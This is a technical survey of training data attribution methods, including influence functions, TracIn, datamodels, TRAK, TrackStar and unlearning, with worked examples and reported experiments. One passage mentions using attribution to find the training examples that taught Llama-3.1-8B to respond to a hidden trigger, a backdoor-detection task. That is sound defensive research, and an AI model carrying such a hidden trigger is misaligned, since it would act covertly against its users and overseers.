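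Detecting the influence of one training example could take an enormous number of training runs. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained image classifiers on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 40 seeds for each half. For the median test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between halves, so changing the seed typically altered the output more than switching to a different random half of the data. If the effects of individual images added up, the variation between seeds would be about 200 times as large as the typical effect of one image. Detecting that effect would then take hundreds of thousands of runs with the image and as many without it. Detecting the effect of an unusually influential image would take far fewer.

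Language models that start from the same pretrained parameters may be less noisy. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on random halves of smaller datasets. The variance between seeds was only 0.19 and 0.39 times the variance between halves, respectively. These experiments leave out the randomness of pretraining, so they can't measure how noisy it would be to remove a web page from the original data and pretrain again.

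Measuring a page's average effect also requires averaging over runs with the page, as well as runs without it. Suppose that the actual model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, that new runs on the same data average 0.70, and that runs without a certain page average 0.69. Comparing the actual model with the runs that lack the page would attribute 0.21 to the page, but 0.20 of that is chance variation between training runs. The same 0.20 would be added to every other page's apparent effect. The page's average effect is the difference between the two averages, 0.01.

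Even then, an average can miss an important effect. If an answer always has a probability of 0.5 with a page in the data, and either 0.1 or 0.9 without it, the average may not change at all. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as any chosen measure of the difference between the possible results with an example and those without it. The measure could be the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the results in one set would have to move to match the other. In a small regression task, removing the example with the greatest Wasserstein influence changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. A different example changed the average most. In a test on handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also predicted which images' removal would make the results of different runs more alike, and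 retraining confirmed the prediction.

People who ask where an output came from usually have one particular model in mind, and an average over models that nobody uses may not answer their question. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the weight of each example varies. Setting an example's weight to zero removes its direct effect while every other example keeps its place in the order. This gives a definite answer about that model without averaging.

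But the answer applies only to that seed, and an example that was decisive in one run might not matter in another. Ilyas and Engstrom also note that with many standard training procedures, slightly different changes to an example's weight can have very different effects on the output. They therefore study procedures that respond more smoothly, which sometimes means changing how the model is trained.

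## Estimating influence from gradients

Measuring the leave-one-out influence of every document would take a separate training run for each one. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the finished model. It calculates how the best parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less, then assumes the shift would continue at the same rate until the example was gone. This works well for simple models with a lot of data, but it can be very inaccurate for an example the model depends on heavily.

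### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang start with the average training loss, L(θ), and give one example z a small extra weight, ε. Training then has to minimize

L(θ) + ε × ℓ(z; θ)

Let θ(ε) stand for the parameters that make this as small as possible. The gradient, written ∇, is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

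H × (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z; θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. It describes how quickly the gradient, or slope of the loss, changes as the parameters move. Where the loss curves sharply upwards, a small move would make the model much worse on its other training examples, while in flatter directions the parameters can move a long way with little harm. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this curvature and estimates how far the example would move the parameters in each direction.

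Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. The last step is to multiply the shift in the parameters by the query's gradient, which is the rate at which the behaviour B changes with each parameter:

I(q, k) ≈ (1/n) × ∇B(q) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zₖ)

Including the Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the query's gradient is 1 for both. One training example has a gradient of 10 on the first parameter only, and another has a gradient of 2 on the second only. Multiplying each by the query's gradient gives 10 and 2, so the first example ranks higher. Dividing by the curvature turns these into 0.1 and 2, so the second example has more influence.

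The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and that training reached it. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier that met these conditions, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They took the 500 images with the largest predicted effects on one test image and retrained without each in turn. The results closely matched the predictions. They also tried a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, where the second derivative is uninformative. The formula greatly overestimated the effects until they replaced the corner with a tight curve in the influence calculation, which raised the correlation with retraining to 0.95.

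### The estimate for three points

The three-point line meets all the conditions, yet the formula still fails for one of its points. The total loss is easier to work with than the average and gives the same answer. The gradient of each point's squared error is 2x(wx − y), and the curvature of the total loss is 2 × (4 + 100 + 1) = 210. The prediction at the query, x = 2, is 2w, so its gradient is 2. The estimate for A is 2 × 7.62 / 210, or 0.073.

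| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated change | Exact change | Leverage | Estimate / (1 − leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | 7.62 | +0.073 | +0.075 | 4/105 | +0.075 |
| B (10, 20) | −9.52 | −0.091 | −1.905 | 100/105 | −1.905 |
| C (1, 1) | 1.90 | +0.018 | +0.018 | 1/105 | +0.018 |

The estimates for A and C are nearly right, but the one for B is too small by a factor of 21. The influence function measures only how fast the prediction starts to fall as B loses weight. B almost determines the line by itself, so the line barely moves while B still has substantial weight. Taking away 90% of B's weight lowers the prediction by 0.571, and taking away the last 10% lowers it by another 1.333.

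The error arises because the derivation drops a term. Removing B also removes its contribution to the curvature, which falls from 210 to 10, but the formula still divides by 210. B's leverage is its share of the curvature, 200/210 or 100/105. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage restores the missing term, and the result is exact for a linear model with squared error. Leverage also appears in Cook's formula, where the second factor is the leverage divided by one minus the leverage.

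In ordinary regression, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters. If there are far more examples than parameters, most examples must therefore have very little leverage, and the uncorrected formula is adequate. That argument doesn't apply to a network with more parameters than training examples.

### Making the Hessian manageable

The Hessian H of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing only the product of H⁻¹ and each query's gradient, which they then compare with the gradient of every training example. They can approximate this product by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, which doesn't require storing H, and the approximation improves with each repetition. One version of this method, LiSSA, uses a randomly chosen training example at each repetition.

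A neural network's Hessian may have no usable inverse, because the loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative curvature. To avoid dividing by zero in flat directions, researchers also use damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

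*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this approach to large language models using a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part using two matrices that have a million entries each and are easy to invert. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs do. The method then uses gradients from the data to correct the approximation's curvature along each of its eigenvectors.

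*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.612, and it fell to 0.523 when the calculation left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Another method, which keeps only the directions of greatest curvature, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation for each pair of texts.

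Bayesian influence functions avoid computing the Hessian. They sample many parameter settings near the trained one by adding noise to further training steps. If the query's loss tends to be low in the samples where a training example's loss is low, giving that example more weight should lower the query's loss. The score for adding weight is therefore the negative of the covariance between the two losses. When the loss is shaped like a simple bowl, the spread of the samples is proportional to H⁻¹, so the method reproduces the classical formula without inverting the Hessian.

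*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports accuracy on a par with the best classical approximations. The method suits small numbers of queries because it doesn't require fitting something like EK-FAC first. In slides on the same work, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that it has scaled to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text, and that how to choose its settings is still an open question. These settings determine how far the samples stray from the actual model.

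### What the formula estimates in an unfinished network

Damping and early stopping change what an influence function estimates, as well as how accurately. Bae and colleagues worked out what the altered formula is estimating, and named it the proximal Bregman response function. It is the setting of the parameters that minimizes

(1/n) × Σ D(new output on zᵢ, current output on zᵢ) − (1/n) × ℓ(zₖ; θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − current θ‖²

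D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far an output has moved. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the new prediction and the current one. The first term therefore penalizes changes to the model's predictions on its training data. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example being removed, which cancels that example's effect on the parameters. The third term keeps the parameters close to their current values.

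The first term matters when training stops early. Suppose training of the three-point line stops at w = 1.5, where the prediction at x = 2 is 3. Removing A and training to the end would raise the prediction by 0.980. Training to the end with A would raise it by 0.905, so only 0.075 of the rise is due to A's absence. Bae and colleagues' objective removes the effect of further training by treating the current predictions as the targets. With no damping, it gives 0.040 for A, and the influence function calculated at w = 1.5 gives 0.038. Both are below 0.075 because the line is closer to A at w = 1.5 than it would be at the end, so A's gradient is smaller.

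Bae and colleagues tested this account by training five kinds of image classifier on handwritten digits, deleting a random training image each time. They compared the change in test loss that the influence function predicted with three other calculations. The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Training the finished model further | Proximal Bregman response |
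|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual correlations are rough, but the pattern is clear. The agreement in the last column is weaker when measured only by the order of the images, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet. The low figures for retraining are also hard to interpret. Random variation between training runs usually outweighs the effect of one image, so even a perfect estimate of that image's average effect would correlate poorly with a single retraining.

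Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a network that hadn't finished training. They used a much easier test, with a network of only 2,616 parameters and the 100 images that had the largest predicted effects. They also continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence function for the proximal Bregman response. "Exact" here refers to the rate of change for a tiny change in weight. When an example is removed entirely, the formula can still be wrong in the way it was for B. Such errors were usually small in Bae and colleagues' experiments, but they grew sharply when the researchers removed more examples at once.

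People who download a model often have only its final parameters, so they can't repeat its training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that people in this position should measure how sensitive the finished model is to each example. Their standard is to train the model further with and without the example, take the difference between the results, and average it over random orderings of the data. For the line that stopped at w = 1.5, this would give 0.075 for A if the further training ran to the end.

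Two common formulas approximate this standard. Using only the slope of the loss gives the dot product of the two gradients, and adding its curvature gives an influence function. In experiments on tables, images and text, the dot product was sometimes very accurate for a short period of further training, then became less so. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer but were never as accurate as the dot product at its best, which is surprising because they use more information.

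### Following the course of training

An example may have done most of its work early in training, long before the final gradients. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which credits each example with the fall in the query's loss during the steps that used it. If every step uses a single example, the credits add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the whole of training. For a small step, the fall is roughly the step size times the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient. Because few people save the model after every step, the practical version adds up these products at a few saved checkpoints:

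TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ × ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(q; θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size then. For a small digit classifier, the single-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

Influence estimates can depend heavily on which checkpoints are used. If the three-point line starts at w = 0, the first gradients are −8 for A, −400 for B and −2 for C, so B accounts for 98% of the initial total. By the end, B's gradient is only a quarter larger than A's. Someone with only the final model would underestimate B's effect on where the line ended up. Similarly, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of their digit classifier's training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did.

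They also tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 photographs after mislabelling 10% of them. A mislabelled image tends to have a large influence on its own loss, since little else in the data supports its label. When the images were ranked by this influence, more than 80% of the mislabelled ones were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for an influence function. But both methods used only the network's last layer to save computation, so the comparison didn't test the full influence function.

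TracIn measures the effect of each training step when it happens and doesn't account for later steps undoing it. In the three-point example, with a step size of 0.001 and all three points in every step, each later step reduces any displacement to 79% of its previous size, since 1 − 0.001 × 210 = 0.79. After ten steps, less than a tenth remains. Unrolling methods include this fading by following a change in one step through all the later steps.

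Unrolling also shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. If A is missing from every step, each step adds a new displacement and shrinks the earlier ones to 0.79 of their size. The total approaches 1 + 0.79 + 0.79² + …, or 4.76, times the effect of one step. One step on A moves the prediction by 0.0152, and multiplying this by 4.76 gives 0.073, the influence function's estimate. An influence function therefore matches unrolling once training has run long enough for new displacements to offset the shrinking of old ones.

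Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, use this connection in a method called SOURCE. Exact unrolling has to keep track of every step, which takes too much memory for a large model. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradients and curvature stay the same within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. For a segment of K steps of size η, it replaces division by the curvature σ with

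(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. In flat directions it is close to ηK, because training stops before the parameters have moved far. Adding damping of 1/(ηK) to an ordinary influence function has much the same effect. This gives a reason for damping, which otherwise looks like a numerical fix, and a way to choose its size.

With more than one segment, SOURCE can also estimate how much of an example's effect remains after a later training stage, such as fine-tuning on different data. It predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did, with a clear advantage when training had stopped early or had several stages.

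MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, does the unrolling without these approximations. It goes backwards through one fixed training run and calculates the rate at which the final output would change with the weight of each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) puts the compute for this backward pass at roughly that of training the model. One pass covers every training example but only one query, so the method takes far less compute than millions of retrainings, but still a lot for thousands of queries.

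MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly, but the influence function only approximates the effect of removing an example. On the three-point line, trained to the end, MAGIC would give −0.091 for B. It works well when removing examples changes the output at a nearly constant rate, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* describes its predictions for removed subsets as near-perfect. Its accuracy depends on how smoothly training responds to small changes, as Ilyas and Engstrom had warned, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores varied with the training recipe.

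### Searching a whole training set

Even when the Hessian is easy to compute, comparing a query with every document in a pretraining corpus requires billions of gradients, each with one entry per model parameter. *TRAK* shortens them by random projection, which replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random weighted sums of its entries and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. TRAK also treats the network as if its output were a linear function of its parameters. Each example's gradient then serves as its input features, and the network becomes a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. That formula includes a version of the leverage correction. To reduce the effect of chance, TRAK combines the results from a handful of trained models.

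TrackStar applies similar ideas to pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used it to search all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. It turns the gradient for each text z into a vector,

G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × (∇ℓ(z; θ) / √V)

and scores a training text by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's.

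V is the average squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. It also makes the result more like the steps taken in training, and it takes little extra computation because the training procedure already tracks V. P is a random projection that reduces each text's gradient to 65,536 numbers. Projecting each text once lets the researchers reuse the results for any later query.

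R is the projected curvature. When Chang and colleagues estimated it from training texts alone, many of the top results matched the wording of the query more than the relevant fact. A query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country" has a lot in common with every other query built on the same template. The researchers therefore mixed in gradients from the queries, at 90% or 99% of the total, which reduced the weight of about 1,000 components that the queries shared. As a result, a text's score for one query depends partly on which other queries the researchers included.

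The final step scales every vector to length 1. Without it, texts with very large gradients ranked highly for many unrelated queries. But scaling discards how strongly a text affects the model. In a model with one parameter, every scaled gradient is either 1 or −1, so A and C would get the same score and B the opposite one. TrackStar's scores are useful for ranking texts by how specifically they affect a query, but they don't estimate how much the output would change if a text were missing. In tests, TrackStar's top-ranked texts raised the probability of the model's answers more than BM25's did, although BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the facts.

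Storage is still an obstacle. At 65,536 numbers per text, the vectors for 365 million passages contain about 24 trillion numbers. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that an earlier projection method spent 96% of its query time loading stored gradients. They store each layer's gradient, which is a table of numbers, as the product of one column and one row, or a few of each. In a test with 233,000 training texts and 1,000 queries, this storage method and a compressed version of the curvature cut the total time from 211 seconds to 7. They also used the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

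### How much of the score is similarity

TrackStar ends by calculating a cosine similarity, and most of the other methods include a dot product between two vectors. One could fairly ask whether gradient influence is just another similarity score, with gradients in place of embeddings. Li and colleagues, who proposed the idea of a specification, answer this by splitting the gradient score into parts:

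score = −(behaviour signal) × (similarity) × (training signal)

The training signal is the rate at which the example's loss changes with the model's output on it. It depends on the right answer, and it is zero if the model already fits the example perfectly. The behaviour signal is the rate at which the measured behaviour changes with the model's output on the query. The similarity term compares how the parameters affect the two outputs, and it can include the inverse Hessian. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient, so it disappears when the example is removed.

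The three-point line has all of these parts. The measured behaviour is the prediction itself, so the behaviour signal is 1.

| Point | Similarity to query | Training signal | Product | Estimated effect of removal (product / 210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | 4 | 3.81 | 15.2 | +0.073 |
| B (10, 20) | 20 | −0.95 | −19.0 | −0.091 |
| C (1, 1) | 2 | 1.90 | 3.8 | +0.018 |

Similarity is positive for all three points, so the direction of influence must come from the training signal. If the behaviour is the loss instead, the behaviour signal is negative when the right answer is 4 and positive when it is 2, which is why B was helpful in one case and harmful in the other. Ordinary representation similarity leaves out both signals, so it matches the effect of a training step only if that step ignores the labels.

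Koh and Liang had already tried removing parts of the formula on their classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the training signal, the formula gave high scores to many images that had almost no influence because the classifier already fitted them well. Without the inverse Hessian, which accounts for curvature, it scored every training 7 as helpful, just as pixel similarity had.

Li and colleagues did the reverse, adding the signals to a plain similarity score. They used the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model, which was trained on examples of which 10% had wrong answers. Their measure is 1 if all the wrong answers come first and about 0.10 if the ranking is random. Representation similarity scored 0.10, and adding either signal alone lowered the score slightly. Adding both raised it to 0.98 in the best of the layers they tried. For the examples with irrelevant explanations, adding both raised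 the score from 0.10 to 0.51. The gain was much smaller when the vectors came from the model's last layer.

The improvement was smaller with mislabelled photographs. A fifth of the labels were wrong, so a random ranking scored about 0.20. Representation similarity scored 0.22, adding the training signal raised this to 0.34, and the best gradient method reached 0.60. A similarity score based on the gradients of the model's outputs, without labels, did no better than chance, so the improvement came from information about the right answers rather than from gradients as such.

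These tasks favour methods that use the labels, because it is nearly impossible to find a wrong label without looking at it. They don't show that the signals would help as much in finding the source of a correct answer. When the task was instead to find the examples that had taught Llama-3.1-8B to respond to a hidden trigger, plain similarity scored higher on average than any of the gradient methods.

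Gradient influence therefore has the form of a similarity score, and similarity is one of its main components. Adding the two signals to a similarity score that takes little compute can give much of the same result. How closely influence and similarity agree also depends on the model. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that distinguished dogs from fish. One judged a new image largely by its distance from the training images, and its influential images were mostly the nearest ones. The other used features from a large neural network, and some of the training images that most helped it recognize a fish were of dogs.

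Those who see gradient-based scores as causal are right that the additional parts come from the training process and change both the sign and the order of the scores. A dot product of gradients can measure a causal effect, because the effect of any sufficiently small training step is such a dot product. A stronger objection is that each approximation moves the score further from the effect of a specified change to the data, so a heavily projected, reweighted and normalized score may not estimate any such effect closely. The score's derivation explains why it might track influence, but confirming that it does requires an experiment on the model.

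## Estimating influence by retraining and by unlearning

An influence function predicts how a model would differ if a training example had been left out, without retraining the model. Other methods do change the model, either by retraining it many times on parts of the data or by making the trained model unlearn something. All of these methods use shortcuts, and each shortcut depends on an assumption that can fail.

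### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat training as a black box. For a given query, they look for a simple function that takes a list of the examples in a training set and predicts the output of a model trained on them. They call this function a datamodel. They build it as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
2. Train a new model on that subset.
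3. Record the new model's output on the query.
4. Repeat this many times, then fit a regression that predicts the output from which examples were present.

The datamodel's prediction for a subset S is

g(S) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The regression chooses the weights that minimize

(1/m) × Σ (g(Sⱼ) − output of model j)² + λ × Σ |wᵢ|

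where m is the number of trained models. The second term penalizes weights other than zero, so examples with no detectable effect tend to get a weight of exactly zero. The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of example i. Removing the example should lower the output by wᵢ.

The three-point line has only seven possible non-empty training sets, so we can fit it to all of them. The output is again the prediction at x = 2.

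| Training set | Actual output | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.000 | 1.998 |
| B | 4.000 | 3.988 |
| C | 2.000 | 2.026 |
| A, B | 3.923 | 3.938 |
| A, C | 2.000 | 1.976 |
| B, C | 3.980 | 3.966 |
| A, B, C | 3.905 | 3.916 |

Without a penalty, the regression gives weights of −0.050 for A, 1.940 for B and −0.021 for C. The datamodel therefore predicts that removing B lowers the output by 1.940. The true drop is 1.905, and the influence function's estimate was 0.091. The datamodel does much better on B because three of the seven lines were fitted without B. It does worse on A, predicting a rise of 0.050 when the true rise is 0.075. A has no effect on the line unless B is also present, and the datamodel averages over cases with and without B.

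For a neural network, this takes an enormous number of training runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. They recorded the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. They used the same models for every image in the dataset, which gave them 60,000 datamodels from one set of training runs. The penalty was essential. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than datamodels fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

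The predictions for new random halves correlated at more than 0.99 with the actual outputs, averaged over 100 models per subset. That figure pools many images, so it partly reflects some images being easier than others, but the relationship also held for individual images. Removing particular examples from the full training set is a harder test, because the datamodels had only been fitted to random halves. When the researchers removed 10 to 1,280 images chosen in various ways, the predicted and actual changes still correlated at 0.96.

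### Datamodel neighbours and feature neighbours

The training images with the largest positive or negative weights usually look like the query image. Those with positive weights tend to be of the same class, and those with negative weights of other classes. A matching method could return both kinds, but wouldn't show that the first kind helps the classifier and the second hurts it.

Ilyas and colleagues compared these neighbours with the nearest neighbours in feature space, the images representation similarity would choose. They asked how many training images they would have to remove before new models misclassified a test image. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 training images chosen by datamodels was enough. The best of the other methods, which included feature distance, TracIn and influence functions, needed more than 600. Averaging the feature distances over 1,000 networks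 didn't help, so the datamodels' advantage didn't come only from using more models. The influence functions in this comparison were a weak competitor because they covered only the network's last layer.

Datamodels also outperformed matching on a task that seems to suit it. In a set of satellite images labelled with their coordinates, the researchers looked for test images taken very close to a training image. The ten training images with the largest weights included the one taken nearby more often than the ten nearest in feature space did. Two photographs of the same place can look different overall, and two different ports can look much alike. A classifier that has trained on the same place does better on the test image, and the regression detects the improvement.

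### Comparing runs with and without an example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had already used random subsets in a simpler way. They estimate the influence of a training image on a test image as

P(correct | training image in the subset) − P(correct | training image not in the subset)

Each trained model counts towards the first probability for the images it trained on and towards the second for the rest, so one set of models gives estimates for every pair of images. Measuring leave-one-out influence directly for 50,000 images, with a standard error of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for the larger ImageNet, training each model on a random 70% of the data.

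When the training image and the test image are the same, the formula measures memorization, or how much a model depends on having seen an image to classify it correctly. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which the model had memorized a training image and that image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%. The retraining confirms the estimates for the group, but not for each pair. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the estimation with two separate sets of 2,000 runs, about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

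In most of the pairs, the two images look alike, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But Feldman and Zhang considered only pairs from the same class, so their search couldn't have found influential images from other classes.

They also tried to save time by training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 memorized images instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training didn't remove most of its effect. The same problem could affect any influence estimate that uses only the last layer.

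Ilyas and colleagues prove that if each model is trained on a random half of the data and the number of training runs is unlimited, Feldman and Zhang's estimates equal the weights of an unpenalized datamodel, apart from a scale factor. In practice, datamodels predicted outputs much better than those estimates did, probably because they were fit using more trained models, a penalty, and a more informative output than whether the answer was correct.

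### When influences do not add up

A linear datamodel assumes that each example contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is in the training set. Suppose that P and Q are copies of the same text, and that either is enough to make a model give a certain answer. The output is 1 if the training set contains P, Q or both, and 0 otherwise. If P and Q each have an independent 50% chance of being in a subset, the regression gives

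g(S) = 0.25 + 0.5 × P + 0.5 × Q

Assigning each copy an influence of 0.5 correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the output by 1. But it also predicts that removing one copy lowers the output by 0.5, when the output would not change. Leave-one-out influence is correctly zero for each copy, but adding the two zeros would suggest that removing both copies also changes nothing.

The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. If each copy has a 10% chance of being included, its weight is 0.9, because the other copy is usually missing. If the chance is 90%, its weight is 0.1. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues found that, for one test image, datamodels based on 10% subsets picked out a group of near-duplicates that those based on 50% subsets missed. They suggest using small subsets to find the effects of large groups of examples, and large subsets when an output depends on only a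 few.

The classifiers were 93% accurate when trained on all of CIFAR-10 but only 72% accurate when trained on a tenth of it. This is a drawback of using small subsets, because an example that strongly affects a poorly trained model may have little effect on the model people use.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that they have very little justification for expecting a linear function to describe the training of a neural network. The linear function worked well in their experiments. Even when they removed up to 20% of the data, the predicted and actual changes remained highly correlated, although individual predictions became less exact. Those experiments all used image classifiers, so they don't establish that influences add up in a language model, where many documents may state the same fact.

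### Unlearning part of the training data

Unlearning methods start from the finished model instead of training new ones. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at predicting a chosen training example. If the model also gets worse at predicting the query, that suggests the example had helped it do so.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, estimate the influence of whole datasets by unlearning them, using a method called UnTrac. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on eight datasets, including Wikipedia, books and news. They then unlearned each dataset separately and measured the change in the model's loss on toxic statements, biased sentences and false answers. For comparison, they also retrained the model without each dataset. These runs had the same number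 of steps as the original, so they measure the effect of replacing a dataset with more data from the other seven, not just deleting it.

| Method | Toxic statements | Biased sentences | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Influence function | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

These are correlations with retraining results when all eight datasets were the same size. UnTrac-Inv reverses the procedure by unlearning the test texts and measuring the change in loss on each training dataset. The unlearning methods did best overall, but with only eight datasets the differences are uncertain. Isonuma and Titov also chose their settings using the toxic statements, which gives their methods an advantage in that column.

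UnTrac's results depend heavily on those settings. On toxic statements, its correlation was 0.42 with Adam, a common training procedure that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and −0.15 with plain gradient steps. Someone without retrained models for comparison might not know which result to believe.

Unlearning can also damage abilities unrelated to the content of the data. If a model unlearns a set of questions with numerical answers, it might stop giving numerical answers to any question. Isonuma and Titov tested for this by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on four small tasks. Two resembled the test task, such as finding the next number, and two were unrelated, such as counting the letters in a word. In each pair, only one task had answers in the same format as the test. Both unlearning methods estimated that the related tasks had more influence than the unrelated ones,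 whatever the format, and retraining gave the same result.

Using unlearning in this way assumes that a model that has unlearned some data resembles one that was never trained on it. But a model that was never trained on a text might still assign it a fairly high probability, because it was trained on similar ones. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can push the text's probability far below that level. It can also do too little, because it has no effect on an example that the model already fits perfectly.

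### Unlearning the output

Running a separate unlearning procedure for each of a million training examples would still take too long. The reverse procedure, which unlearns the generated output, needs only one run per query. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) applies it to diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. In training, a diffusion model is given pictures with added noise and learns to predict the noise. Its loss on a picture is the average squared error of those predictions.

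The researchers start with a generated picture and its caption, and make the model unlearn the picture as if it had been in the training data. Simply raising the loss on the picture would also ruin the model's other abilities, so they minimize

−ℓ(picture; θ) + (n/2) × (θ − θ₀) · F(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original parameters and n is the number of training images. F is the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the training loss. The second term therefore penalizes changes that would make the model worse at its training images. To keep F manageable, the researchers use only one number per parameter. A single step is often enough:

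θ = θ₀ + (α/n) × F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(picture; θ₀)

where α sets the size of the step. They change only some of the parameters in the layers that connect the caption to the picture. Finally, they calculate the loss on every training image before and after this step. The images whose loss rises most are the ones they count as influential.

For a very small step, the change in loss is proportional to the product of the two gradients with F⁻¹ between them. This product is an influence function. The unlearning method instead takes a larger step, or several, and measures the resulting losses directly.

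Wang and colleagues tested the method on a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-ranked training images, trained a new model from scratch, and measured the increase in loss on that picture. They did this for each method, with three different numbers of images removed. The table shows the increase in loss, multiplied by 1,000.

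| How the removed images were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similar captions | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Similar image features (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning the picture | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

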